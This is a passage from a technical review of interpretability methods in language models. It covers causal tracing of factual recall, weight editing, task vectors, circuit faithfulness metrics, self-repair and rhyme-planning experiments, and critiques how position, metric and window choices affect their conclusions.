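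Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's machinery as well as removing the subject. Their evidence comes from another task, completing "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Some attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the name they attend to, and normally put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When noise was added to the second "John", these heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally direct the copying heads. This fully recovered the model's preference for "Mary" after a swap of names, but only about half of it after noise. So when tracing uses noise, part of the effect it measures may be the repair of damage that no real input would cause. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did.

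The metric affects which token seems to matter. Zhang and Nanda compared two metrics, the probability of the right answer and the logit difference, which is the right answer's score minus a wrong answer's score. For each metric, they added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
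|---|---|---|
| swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The claim that the last subject token is special therefore looks strong in one cell of this table and fails in another, on the same model. Probability does not rise linearly with the answer's score. If the scores of all other tokens stay fixed, raising the answer's score by 2 takes its probability from 1% to 7%, or from 50% to 88%, so probability exaggerates large restorations relative to small ones. Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer, because if the corruption has already pushed the probability near zero, they have little room to lower it. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens where possible and using the logit difference.

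### A window is more than the sum of its layers

Zhang and Nanda also restored each MLP separately and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. In the original setting, which corrupts the input with noise and measures probability, restoring the layers together gave a peak effect 1.40 times this sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

They offer two explanations. The first is that if we restore only the MLP output at layer 15, the MLP at layer 16 still receives a partly corrupted activation and adds its own corrupted output, which restoring a window of layers prevents. The second is that the layers may jointly compute something that none of them can compute alone.

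Measuring effects in probability can produce some of the excess even without any such interaction. Suppose the corrupted run gives the right answer a probability of 8%, and restoring each of three layers adds exactly 1 to its score. Restoring one layer raises the probability to 19%, a gain of 11 points, so the three separate gains sum to 33. Restoring all three together adds 3 to the score and raises the probability to 64%, a gain of 56 points. This effect can't explain all of the excess, because Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% across both metrics.

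Patching a wide window of layers can thus make one layer seem responsible for what its neighbours do, while patching a narrow window can miss an effect spread over several layers. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that no layer or band of layers stood out when runs with a correct answer were patched into runs with an incorrect one, a single layer at a time. The paper notes that the processing could be spread out, or local but undetected, and that patching several consecutive layers would help to decide between the two. Zhang and Nanda suggest starting with single layers and widening the window only if the single-layer effects are small. Steering several layers at once, as some work on deception does, also makes it hard to tell which layer is responsible.

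### Where tracing points and where editing works

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one MLP as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k_*$ is the MLP's inner activation at the subject's last token. The value $v_*$ is an output vector, found by optimisation, that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. ROME then sets

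$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying out gives $\hat W k_* = v_*$, so the subject now retrieves the new answer, while $C$ keeps the disturbance to other memories small.

ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm the tracing results. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether an edit works better at the layers where tracing locates the fact. They traced 652 facts in the 28-layer GPT-J, using five-layer windows, and edited each fact at nine layers. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

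These figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they look, because ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. That leaves little variation for tracing to explain, and most of the 94.7% presumably reflects the failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most reliably, though only by about 3 points, on an artificial task that copied its own set-up, where the goal was to edit the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

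Hase and colleagues conclude that localisation and editing address different questions. Tracing is used to find which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, and editing experiments test where changing the weights best alters the model's output. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. This seems right to us, since ROME optimises $v_*$ until the rest of the model turns it into the desired answer. If so, a successful edit is no better evidence of where a fact is stored than a successful steering vector is.

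Tracing can be defended on two grounds. It drew attention to the last subject token, and ROME does work better on average there than at other tokens, though Hase and colleagues point out that a test fact by fact would be stronger evidence. And if any middle MLP could store a fact, as Meng and colleagues conjectured, edits should succeed at many layers. But then a successful edit at layer 6 gives no reason to think that the original fact was at layer 6. For many facts, moreover, the tracing effect peaked outside the middle layers, at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, whereas people usually edit layers 4 to 9 in GPT-J.

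### From the subject to the last token

The two sites in causal tracing suggest that the model moves information from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens in a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and changed nothing else.

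Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation (such as "is owned by"), had its largest effect at earlier layers, where it reduced the probability by 35% to 45%. So the last token seems to receive information about the relation before it receives the answer from the subject tokens.

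The two peaks appeared at nearly all window widths from 1 to 21 layers. The exception was the relation in GPT-2 XL, where blocking a single layer had no visible effect, so an experiment that used only single layers would have missed that stage. The size of the drop also depends on whether the last token can attend to the first token, because these models perform worse when it cannot, whatever the first token is. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest drop for the subject shrank from 60% to 40%.

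Further experiments suggest that the model assembles the answer in stages. Removing the early MLP outputs at the subject's last token, ten layers at a time, cut the share of subject-related words decodable there by about 88%. Removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. The subject's activation thus comes to hold many attributes, and attention in the upper layers extracts one. In 68% of GPT-2 XL's answers, at least one attention layer's output to the prompt's last token had the answer as its top word. In 30% of these extraction events, a head's own weights mapped the subject to the answer. Part of the association may therefore be in the attention weights of the upper layers, well above the middle MLPs.

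The handover from an earlier token to the final one also occurs in newer models, for information that the prompt supplies. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) used prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and patched one token at one layer from a prompt with a different subject. In OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the patch worked at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late ones. In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B choose between "able" and "unable" after clauses joined by "so" or "yet". Patching the conjunction changed the answer in the early to middle layers. In Llama, patching the full activation at the last token took effect from around layer 15. The weekday in the Llama model described earlier moves at a similar depth. The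 question of which token holds the information by the time of the edit also applies to rhymes.

### Image tokens after layer 12

A model that takes images converts them into tokens and places these alongside the text tokens. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) set the activations at all image tokens to zero at one layer of LLaVA-Next 7B and asked the model to describe the picture. Doing this in the early layers ruined the description, but after layer 12 it made hardly any difference. Yet a linear classifier could tell from these tokens what kind of object the image showed throughout the model, so the later layers still held this information even though the description no longer seemed to depend on it.

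Rajaram and colleagues also found that steering the image tokens works less well in deeper layers, which also supports this conclusion, but two details limit it. First, they had another model judge how coherent each description was, so a fluent description of the wrong picture could score well. Second, zeroing the image tokens above layer 12 leaves them intact in lower layers, where each newly generated token can still attend to the picture. The experiment therefore shows only that the model can do without reading the image tokens above layer 12, not that the prompt's text tokens have absorbed everything by then. Blocking attention to the image at all layers, but only for tokens after the prompt, would test whether the generated tokens still need to read it.

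### Newer models

A re-test first needs a model that can recall the fact. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports traces of the Space Needle sentence in six models of one family. Five of them gave "Seattle" almost no probability even without noise. In the largest, Pythia-12B, two groups of layers appeared, as in GPT-2 XL. But in the earlier group, restoring any one of the three subject tokens, not just the last, brought back much of the answer. These results come from only one sentence.

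Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 100 facts in each of 17 models. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had the largest effect, as before. In Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, but further tests disagreed about how much attention matters. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, restoring an activation and then putting back the corrupted output of the strongest attention layer reduced the effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the strongest MLP layer. Yet zeroing five consecutive layers of early attention left far fewer words related to the subject among the model's top 50 tokens.

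Choe and colleagues rely on the zeroing result and conclude that Qwen models recall facts more through early attention than through MLPs. However, the zeroing experiment also used a wider window, a different replacement value and a different measure of success, and any of these could explain the conflict. We think a simpler reading fits all three results. A name often consists of several tokens, and early attention has to gather them at the last one before an MLP can retrieve the fact. Restoring that attention output would bring back the rest of the name, and zeroing it would lose the name. Corrupting the output after the name is already in place would do little. Early attention could then be essential without storing any facts. Choe and colleagues explore tokenization as a possible cause but leave the question open.

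Many recent models replace each MLP with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, added noise to the subject and restored the combined expert output at the last prompt token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the best layer was 44 of 48. Meng and colleagues' result for GPT-2 XL, layer 17 of 48, came from patching the subject instead, so the difference between the two layers does not by itself show that newer models store facts much later.

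Within layer 44, a single expert accounted for 51% of the average recovery, although restoring it never made the right answer the model's first choice. In Mixtral, the other model, the selected expert did worse than the other active ones, but the pair the model normally uses together did better than other pairs. A successful patch of a whole layer therefore doesn't show that any one part of it holds the fact. Lu and colleagues say that their method does not identify where knowledge is stored.

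The two sites also appear in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens and can attend to text on both sides. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late attention site at the answer. The peak is weaker than in ordinary models, so recall seems more spread out. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that in LLaDA-8B, the effect moves from the subject to the masked answer only in the last few layers.

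### What "stored in layer L" could still mean

The claim that a fact is stored in layer $L$ may mean that activations there carry the fact. Tracing tests this, but the claim must specify a token, and it usually holds for a range of layers. The claim may instead mean that the weights of layer $L$ supply the fact. Experiments that freeze or remove MLPs provide evidence about this, and in most of the models they point to a band of early and middle MLPs rather than a single layer. If the claim means that editing layer $L$ changes the fact, it is true of nearly every layer in GPT-J, so it doesn't distinguish layer $L$ from the others. And if patching the subject stops working after layer $L$, that layer may only be where the model has finished copying the information elsewhere.

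The strictest reading is that layer $L$ holds the fact and other layers do not. To support it, we would want to show that damaging $L$ makes the model lose this fact but keep others about the same subject, and that equal damage to neighbouring layers leaves the fact intact. Hase and colleagues came closest to this test when they tried to erase facts, and the tracing results barely helped to predict at which layer erasure would work.

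## In-context tasks and circuits: one position, several or all

The prompt about the Space Needle names its subject once, so a researcher can look for the fact token by token. Other prompts give the model the same information several times. If a prompt contains five examples of a task, such as "cat" followed by "CAT", and then a new word, the model usually continues the pattern without being told the rule. This is called in-context learning. Every example carries evidence about the task, so editing one token leaves most of the evidence in place.

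### Overwriting the examples

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) tried to change which task Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer model, performed. They used eight simple tasks, such as writing a word in capitals, repeating it, counting its letters or giving its antonym. The model received five examples of one task and then a new input. Cheng and Zhang overwrote activations at one layer with averages from ten prompts for a different task. They then measured the transfer rate, which is how often the model performed that other task on the new input.

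Cheng and Zhang got a transfer rate of 0% when they overwrote a single position. They tried the last token of the last example and the first token of the new input at all 28 layers, and a separator token at layer 14. Yet a probe on the last token of the last example distinguished the eight tasks with 100% accuracy from layer 4 upwards. On the first token of the new input, the probe's accuracy peaked at 83%.

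The probe's success means little here because the last token of an example belongs to an answer. That token may be a digit or a word in capitals, which alone reveals much of the task. The probe was already 75% accurate at the lowest layer.

The result changed completely when Cheng and Zhang overwrote many tokens at once. These figures are for layer 8, with 50 trials for each of the first three rows, where the examples showed repetition and the new activations came from prompts about capitals:

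| Positions overwritten | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| all tokens of the five examples | 96% |
| all answer tokens in the examples | 94% |
| all input tokens in the examples | 0% |
| the last example only | 0% |

For three pairs of tasks that transfer well, they also overwrote random subsets of the roughly 19 answer tokens. Overwriting one or three tokens gave 0%, five or seven gave 1%, ten gave 10%, and all of them gave 90%. Overwriting every other token gave 2%.

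Cheng and Zhang read this steep rise as a sign that each answer token contributes something necessary and that there is little redundancy, but their ablations suggest that the original task is highly redundant, like the fact in the maximum example at the start. When they set the last example token to zero or to random values at layer 14, the model still performed the original task every time, and adding noise to that token had no effect at any layer. Switching tasks requires removing the old task as well as supplying the new one, and a few intact answer tokens appear to be enough to prevent the switch. An experiment could separate these two requirements by blanking out all the answer tokens and then putting the new task's activation at just one.

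Transfer also depended on the layer. With all the example tokens overwritten, it was 15% at layer 4, 96% at layer 8, 60% at layer 10, 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16. Only the rough shape of this curve is usable, because Cheng and Zhang report ten trials at each layer other than 8, and ten trials cannot produce a rate of 15%. Noise at the first token of the new input cut accuracy by 53% to 100% up to layer 14 and by at most 7% from layer 16. By then the later tokens have presumably received the information they need from the examples, as the last token does when the model recalls a fact.

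The 96% comes from one of the best pairs of tasks. Cheng and Zhang report a mean of 16.7% over all 56 ordered pairs, though their table of individual pairs averages about 12%. Only seven pairs reached 50%, and all seven involved capitals, repetition, letter counts or doubling a number. The transfer rate was 0% even between writing a word in capitals and writing it in capitals with a full stop. Cheng and Zhang infer that the answer tokens hold a template for the form of the output rather than an abstract rule.

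For most pairs, overwriting every example token also had little or no effect. This is no better evidence that the examples are irrelevant than the single-token failure was. The replacement may have been unsuitable, since averaging over ten prompts can blur the information required for the task.

### One position with nothing to compete against

Earlier work moved tasks between prompts by editing a single position. A task vector is the activation at one layer, usually at the last token before the answer, in a prompt with several examples. It replaces the corresponding activation in a prompt with no examples. A function vector serves the same purpose, but it is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and researchers add it to the activation instead of replacing the activation.

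These experiments used prompts without examples, so the vector had no other task to displace. Cheng and Zhang's prompts contained five examples of the wrong task, which probably explains the conflicting results. Cheng and Zhang also edited tokens further from the answer. Their result therefore doesn't show that one activation is too small to hold a task.

Success with a single position does not generalize well across models and tasks. Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested both kinds of vector on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They tried every layer, kept the best one, and compared its accuracy with the same model's accuracy when given five examples. The table gives the share of model and task combinations that reached a given fraction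 of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | at least 50% | at least 75% | at least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| function vector, tuned settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These numbers overstate how well the methods work, because Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues picked the best layer and settings after seeing the results. The best layer varied widely across models and tasks. Task vectors often did well at their best layer but poorly on average over layers, so a replication that used the layer from an earlier paper could easily show no effect.

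The two rows for function vectors differ only in the strength of the vector and the number of heads that contribute to it. Tuning these raised the share of combinations that reached 90% from 20% to 52%, so many of the failures under default settings had more to do with the settings than with the model. For capital cities in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Function vectors rest on the idea that a handful of heads carry the task, but a vector built from only a handful would have had no effect in this case. Translation from English also needed more heads than translation into English.

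None of the architectural features that Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues compared, such as depth, number of heads and vocabulary size, explained the differences between models. Models with further training after pretraining did better with function vectors on average and worse with task vectors. Task vectors worked fairly well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, which is some evidence that failures in small models need not carry over to larger ones.

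### A circuit and its tokens

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out a task. The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 small and performs indirect object identification, the task of completing the John and Mary sentences on which Zhang and Nanda tested the effect of noise. The model has to detect which name occurs twice and write the other one. The name-copying heads are part of this circuit.

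*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2023) describes the circuit as 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, assigned to particular tokens such as the second "John" or the end of the prompt. The circuit includes 18% of the heads but only 1.1% of all head-token combinations. Most of its apparent simplicity therefore comes from its claims about position, which a test that ignores position doesn't check.

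The usual test is faithfulness. A circuit is faithful, in the definition of Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, if one can ablate every connection outside it without changing the model's behaviour on the task. For the two names, the score is

$$F = 100\% \times \frac{\text{average of } D_{\text{circuit}}}{\text{average of } D_{\text{full}}},$$

where $D$ is again the right answer's score minus the wrong one's, measured with everything outside the circuit ablated and then with the model intact. Wang and colleagues obtained 87%.

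### One score for every position

Wang and colleagues worked largely by hand, which takes too long for most tasks. Automatic methods instead score every connection, or edge, between components. Patching edges one at a time is expensive, so many methods use a linear approximation called attribution patching:

$$g(e) \approx (z^* - z)\cdot\nabla M.$$

Here $z$ is the edge's value in the normal run, $z^*$ is its value in a run on another input, and $\nabla M$ is the gradient of the output measure $M$ with respect to the value that arrives at the end of the edge. The product estimates how much patching that edge would change $M$.

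Most automatic methods then add up an edge's scores over all tokens and keep or drop the edge everywhere. This is convenient because prompts differ in length, and the seventh token of one sentence may have no counterpart in another. But Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out two errors that it causes. Three invented edges illustrate both:

| Edge | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 | token 4 | Sum | Largest effect |
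|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| B | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| C | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | 12 | 3 |

Edge A has the two largest effects in the table, but they have opposite signs, so it ranks last when the effects are summed. Edge C ranks first because it has a small effect at every token. Ranking by the largest effect at any token would reverse the order.

Haklay and colleagues measured how much ignoring positions changes the ranking of edges in GPT-2 small on the name task. They ranked the edges with and without cancellation between tokens, then compared the top 1% of each list. The two lists differed in 17.1% of their edges, compared with 3.9% when the same ranking method was used on different subsets of the data. Comparing the sum of absolute effects with the largest single effect gave a similar gap, 17.5% against 3.6%.

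Their own method scores each edge separately at every token. It also scores the connections between tokens inside an attention head by estimating the effect of patching a single query, key or value. To compare prompts of different lengths, it divides them into labelled spans, such as the first name, the second name and the action. A two-name prompt then has about 590,000 edges in GPT-2 small and about 26 million in Llama-3-8B.

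On a second task, continuing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, the position-aware circuits were about as faithful as circuits that ignore positions, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Haklay and colleagues also found smaller circuits at high faithfulness for the name task in both models and for a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B. Some of the reduction must come from how edges are counted, because a circuit that ignores positions has to include each of its edges at every token. This count is fair if the circuit is supposed to explain what happens at each token, but less fair if it is only a list of parts.

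Defining a position still requires judgement. For the task with years, a language model proposed spans that grouped all four digits of the starting year. Small circuits built on these spans were less faithful than those built on a human scheme that separated the century from the last two digits, which matter for the answer. When Haklay and colleagues also told the language model which tokens influenced the output most, it made the same separation. Because the method still adds up signed scores within a span, opposite effects can cancel there as well. The researchers also had to treat prompts with the two names in different orders as separate datasets, since a shared span would have mixed the name the model should write with the name it should avoid.

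### What a faithfulness score depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, changed the details of the test on Wang and colleagues' circuit. Wang and colleagues had obtained the original 87% by replacing head outputs with averages over similar prompts that contain three unrelated names. They replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit at every token, and the outputs of heads in the circuit at every token except those where the circuit gives them a role.

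| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| ablate connections instead of whole heads | rises |
| use values from single prompts instead of averages | falls |
| ignore the circuit's token positions | falls |
| average over more prompts | rises |
| compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | rises |

The first change brings the score close to 150%, according to a blog post about the paper with the same title. A score above 100% means that the isolated circuit favors the right name by a larger margin than the whole model does, so 150% is a worse match than 87%. Ablating whole heads leaves intact some connections between the circuit's heads that the circuit's description omits, so the published score measures a larger circuit than the published diagram shows.

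The last change in the table is the order of averaging and dividing, which can affect the score. Suppose the full model's $D$ is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so dividing them gives a score of 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the real data, some single-prompt percentages reach the tens of thousands, probably because the full model's $D$ is sometimes close to zero. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

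A second circuit, which completes the documentation of Python functions in a tiny attention-only model, shows the effect of position more clearly. Its discoverers specified tokens for its connections but did not restrict the connections to those tokens when they tested it. In that test, the circuit alone gave the right answer on 58% of prompts, slightly more than the whole model's 56%. When Miller and colleagues confined the circuit's heads to their specified tokens, the score dropped sharply. Evidently, what the heads do at tokens outside the description is also important for getting the right answer.

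Testing the circuit only at its specified tokens lowered the score on the documentation task and raised it on the two-names task. In both cases, this stricter test removed the activity of the circuit's own heads at other tokens. That activity helped on the documentation task and presumably worked against the right answer on the names task. A higher score under one choice of tokens therefore doesn't by itself make that choice better. Miller and colleagues recommend matching the test to the claim, so a circuit defined at specific tokens should be tested at those tokens.

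Other choices may have no correct answer until the task is defined. Miller and colleagues use a miniature transformer compiled from a known program, which reports at each token what share of the preceding characters were x's. One of its connections carries only the token's position, which is the same for every input. The connection looks unnecessary when it is patched from another input, because the correct value stays in place, but essential when it is set to zero, because the value is lost. Which result is right depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task.

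This affected an earlier comparison of three discovery methods on such compiled models. The comparison defined the correct circuit by ablating with zeros, while the methods ablated with values from other inputs, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both and had the methods score connections directly, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

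### Many circuits for one computation

More than one circuit can pass the same test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should answer D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. For each of four frequency bands and one mixed condition, they ran three searches in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

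A circuit found on one band also worked on the others, although the circuits differed between bands and those for rare tokens were larger. The edges that most bands shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest, and activations from different bands were interchangeable. Repeating the search on the same band also produced different circuits that did the same thing. Someone who compared only the diagrams might therefore have wrongly concluded that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

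Such a null result could also come from a test that cannot detect differences. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation in six of them that the rules used different components. The analysis that had given the null result then found differences in the circuits and in what they did. It did not examine token positions, so the models that gave the null result might still handle rare and common words differently at particular tokens.

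When edges are redundant, a search can return different circuits for the same computation depending on the order in which it tests them. If either of two edges is enough, the search deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. The remaining edge then seems necessary, but only because the search has already removed its alternative.

Hanna and colleagues compared two discovery methods whose circuits both shared most of their components with circuits found by direct intervention, but one method's circuits were more faithful. Component overlap therefore doesn't reliably show whether two circuits do the same thing or explain the model equally well.

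Which connections a test keeps also matters more than circuit diagrams suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared a strict test, which keeps only the edges found by the search, with a loose test, which keeps all outgoing connections of any component that starts one of those edges. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher under the loose test, so a circuit can pass with connections that the search did not select.

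### When another component takes over

Redundant components are already active before an ablation, whereas in self-repair a later component changes its output because an earlier one is missing. Suppose a head adds 2 to the correct name's score, and a later head that normally adds nothing adds 1.6 when the first is ablated. The score then falls by only 0.4, so a search that ablates one head at a time ranks the first head as unimportant, although only that head raised the score in the normal run.

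In the name task, Wang and colleagues found that ablating the main heads that copy the right name reduced the difference between the two names' scores by only about 5%, because other heads took over the copying. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern between whole attention layers.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overshot the original effect. Part of it came from the model rescaling the final activation to a standard size before computing the scores of possible next tokens. If removing a head's contribution makes the activation smaller, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. They found that this alone could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect, so repair does not always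 require a backup component.

In the invented example, a researcher can measure the first head's direct effect by removing it and holding the later head at its normal value. The score then falls by 2. Ablating both heads gives the same answer here, but the researcher must already have found the later one. Ablating the first head at more token positions may not help, because the backup head may act at the same token, as it does in the name task.

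Both numbers are correct. The 2 is the head's contribution when the model runs normally, and the 0.4 is the effect of removing it. Saying that a head "is responsible for" a behaviour could mean either, and the difference is large in a model with strong self-repair.

### Patching the whole sequence

Changing every position leaves no intact copy behind, but it may not be the safest choice. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) changed every position as a control in models that accept speech. They wanted to know whether the models use tone of voice, for instance to tell a question from a statement with the same words.

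They ran the model on two recordings, copied the late-layer activation just before the answer from one run to the other, and measured the change in the log-odds of the two possible answers. In each table cell, the first number is the effect of patching in the activation from a recording of a question, a happy voice or an angry voice. The second is the effect of patching in the activation from the opposite recording, and should be negative.

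| Model and contrast | Answer token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, question or statement | +1.15 / −1.15 | +1.15 / −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, happy or sad | +3.23 / −3.17 | +1.12 / −1.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, angry or neutral | +3.37 / −3.38 | +3.23 / −1.20 |
| Phi-4-multimodal, question or statement | +1.69 / −1.80 | +3.19 / +1.65 |
| Phi-4-multimodal, happy or sad | +1.00 / −1.08 | −0.10 / −2.89 |
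| Phi-4-multimodal, angry or neutral | +0.54 / −0.47 | −0.37 / −0.46 |

Patching one token has nearly equal and opposite effects in the two directions in every row. Patching all tokens still changes the output, but this symmetry largely disappears. In Phi-4, patching in a statement even made the answer "question" more likely. An experimenter who tested only the first direction in this row would have preferred to patch all tokens, because the effect was almost twice as large.

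Peng and Nuchged take the control as further evidence that the causal site is the answer token, but its results suggest that the activations were misaligned. A complete and correctly aligned overwrite of a layer reproduces the other run's answer, so two recordings with log-odds of $a$ and $b$ should have given exactly opposite changes of $a-b$ and $b-a$, but they did not. Recordings of the same words often differ in length, so an activation from the middle of one word could easily have ended up at the start of another.

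On this reading, we can't tell from the control whether the audio tokens still matter at that layer. But it does show how a larger intervention can be worse than a smaller one, since each added position is another chance to put a value where the model would never have computed it. With recordings of equal length, one could run a better test by starting with the answer token and adding earlier tokens a few at a time.

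## Planning a rhyme: the last word or the line break

A model that completes a rhyming couplet has to end the second line with a word that rhymes with the end of the first. It could choose the rhyme when it reaches the end of the second line, or choose it before starting the line and write towards it. If it chooses the rhyme first, the activations at some token before the second line should encode the choice, and changing them should change the ending.

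### Rabbit, habit and green

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such a token in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They analysed the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs and splits their activity into 30 million features, few of which are active at once. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line.

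Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed both features and added a "green" feature from another poem, intervening on one token at a time. The ending changed only when they intervened at the newline. The rest of the line could change too. For example, with "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" and dropped the comparison. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

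The sweep over tokens is limited evidence for the newline because it used features that are active only there. It shows where those features work, but the model may represent the rhyme differently at other tokens. In the same analysis, features on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for the rhyming sound, which in turn activate features for "rabbit" and "habit". *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Anthropic study did not analyse the activations on that last word.

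To say that a model "plans its rhyme at the newline" is to make three claims, which need different experiments:

| Claim | What to change | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| the model plans its rhyme | the end of the first line | the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme |
| this token holds the plan | this token alone, layer by layer | whether the rhyme changes |
| later text reads the plan from this token | attention from the second line back to this token | whether the model still rhymes |

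### Readable in many models, used in one

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the last word with the newline in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In their terms, a site has a planning-compatible representation if a probe can decode the coming rhyme word there much better than at other tokens. It is a causally active planning site if replacing its activation with one from a run aimed at another rhyme redirects the output to that rhyme.

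The probing experiment used 1,200 generated couplets, with the second lines removed so that each model could write its own. Linear probes trained on 1,000 of these couplets predicted the rhyme word in the other 200. This word came on average eight tokens after the newline. On ordinary text, probes predicting the token eight positions ahead did about as well as guessing from word frequencies. Probes at the newline of a couplet did far better, and in the larger models they also outperformed probes at the first token of the second line. The largest gap between these two positions grew from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma model to 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen and Llama, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters but clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

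Ma and Rui note that the newline's activation could encode the rhyme just because the newline attends to the rhyme word, even if nothing later uses that information. They therefore patched activations between five pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first line ends with "a sudden sense of fright" in one prompt and "a sudden sense of fear" in the other. Each prompt also included the first words of the second line, which were "and hoped that" in this pair. They copied one activation from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, sampled 20 continuations and counted how many rhymed with "fear". One successful patch, at the last word of the first line, produced "and hoped that someone would appear".

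In the 62-layer Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word changed the rhyme in the early layers but largely stopped doing so around layer 30. Patching the newline began to work at about the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where 63% of the lines switched to the other rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). Patching the comma between the two tokens had almost no effect at any layer. The rhyme thus comes to depend on a later token, much as a recalled fact comes to depend on the end of a prompt rather than the subject. This shift does not occur in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, where patching the last word remained effective throughout and patching the newline did almost nothing at any layer, although probes could read the rhyme at the newline.

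Ma and Rui also patched all layers of a token at once, and those results hide the handover:

| Model | Last word, all layers | Newline, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

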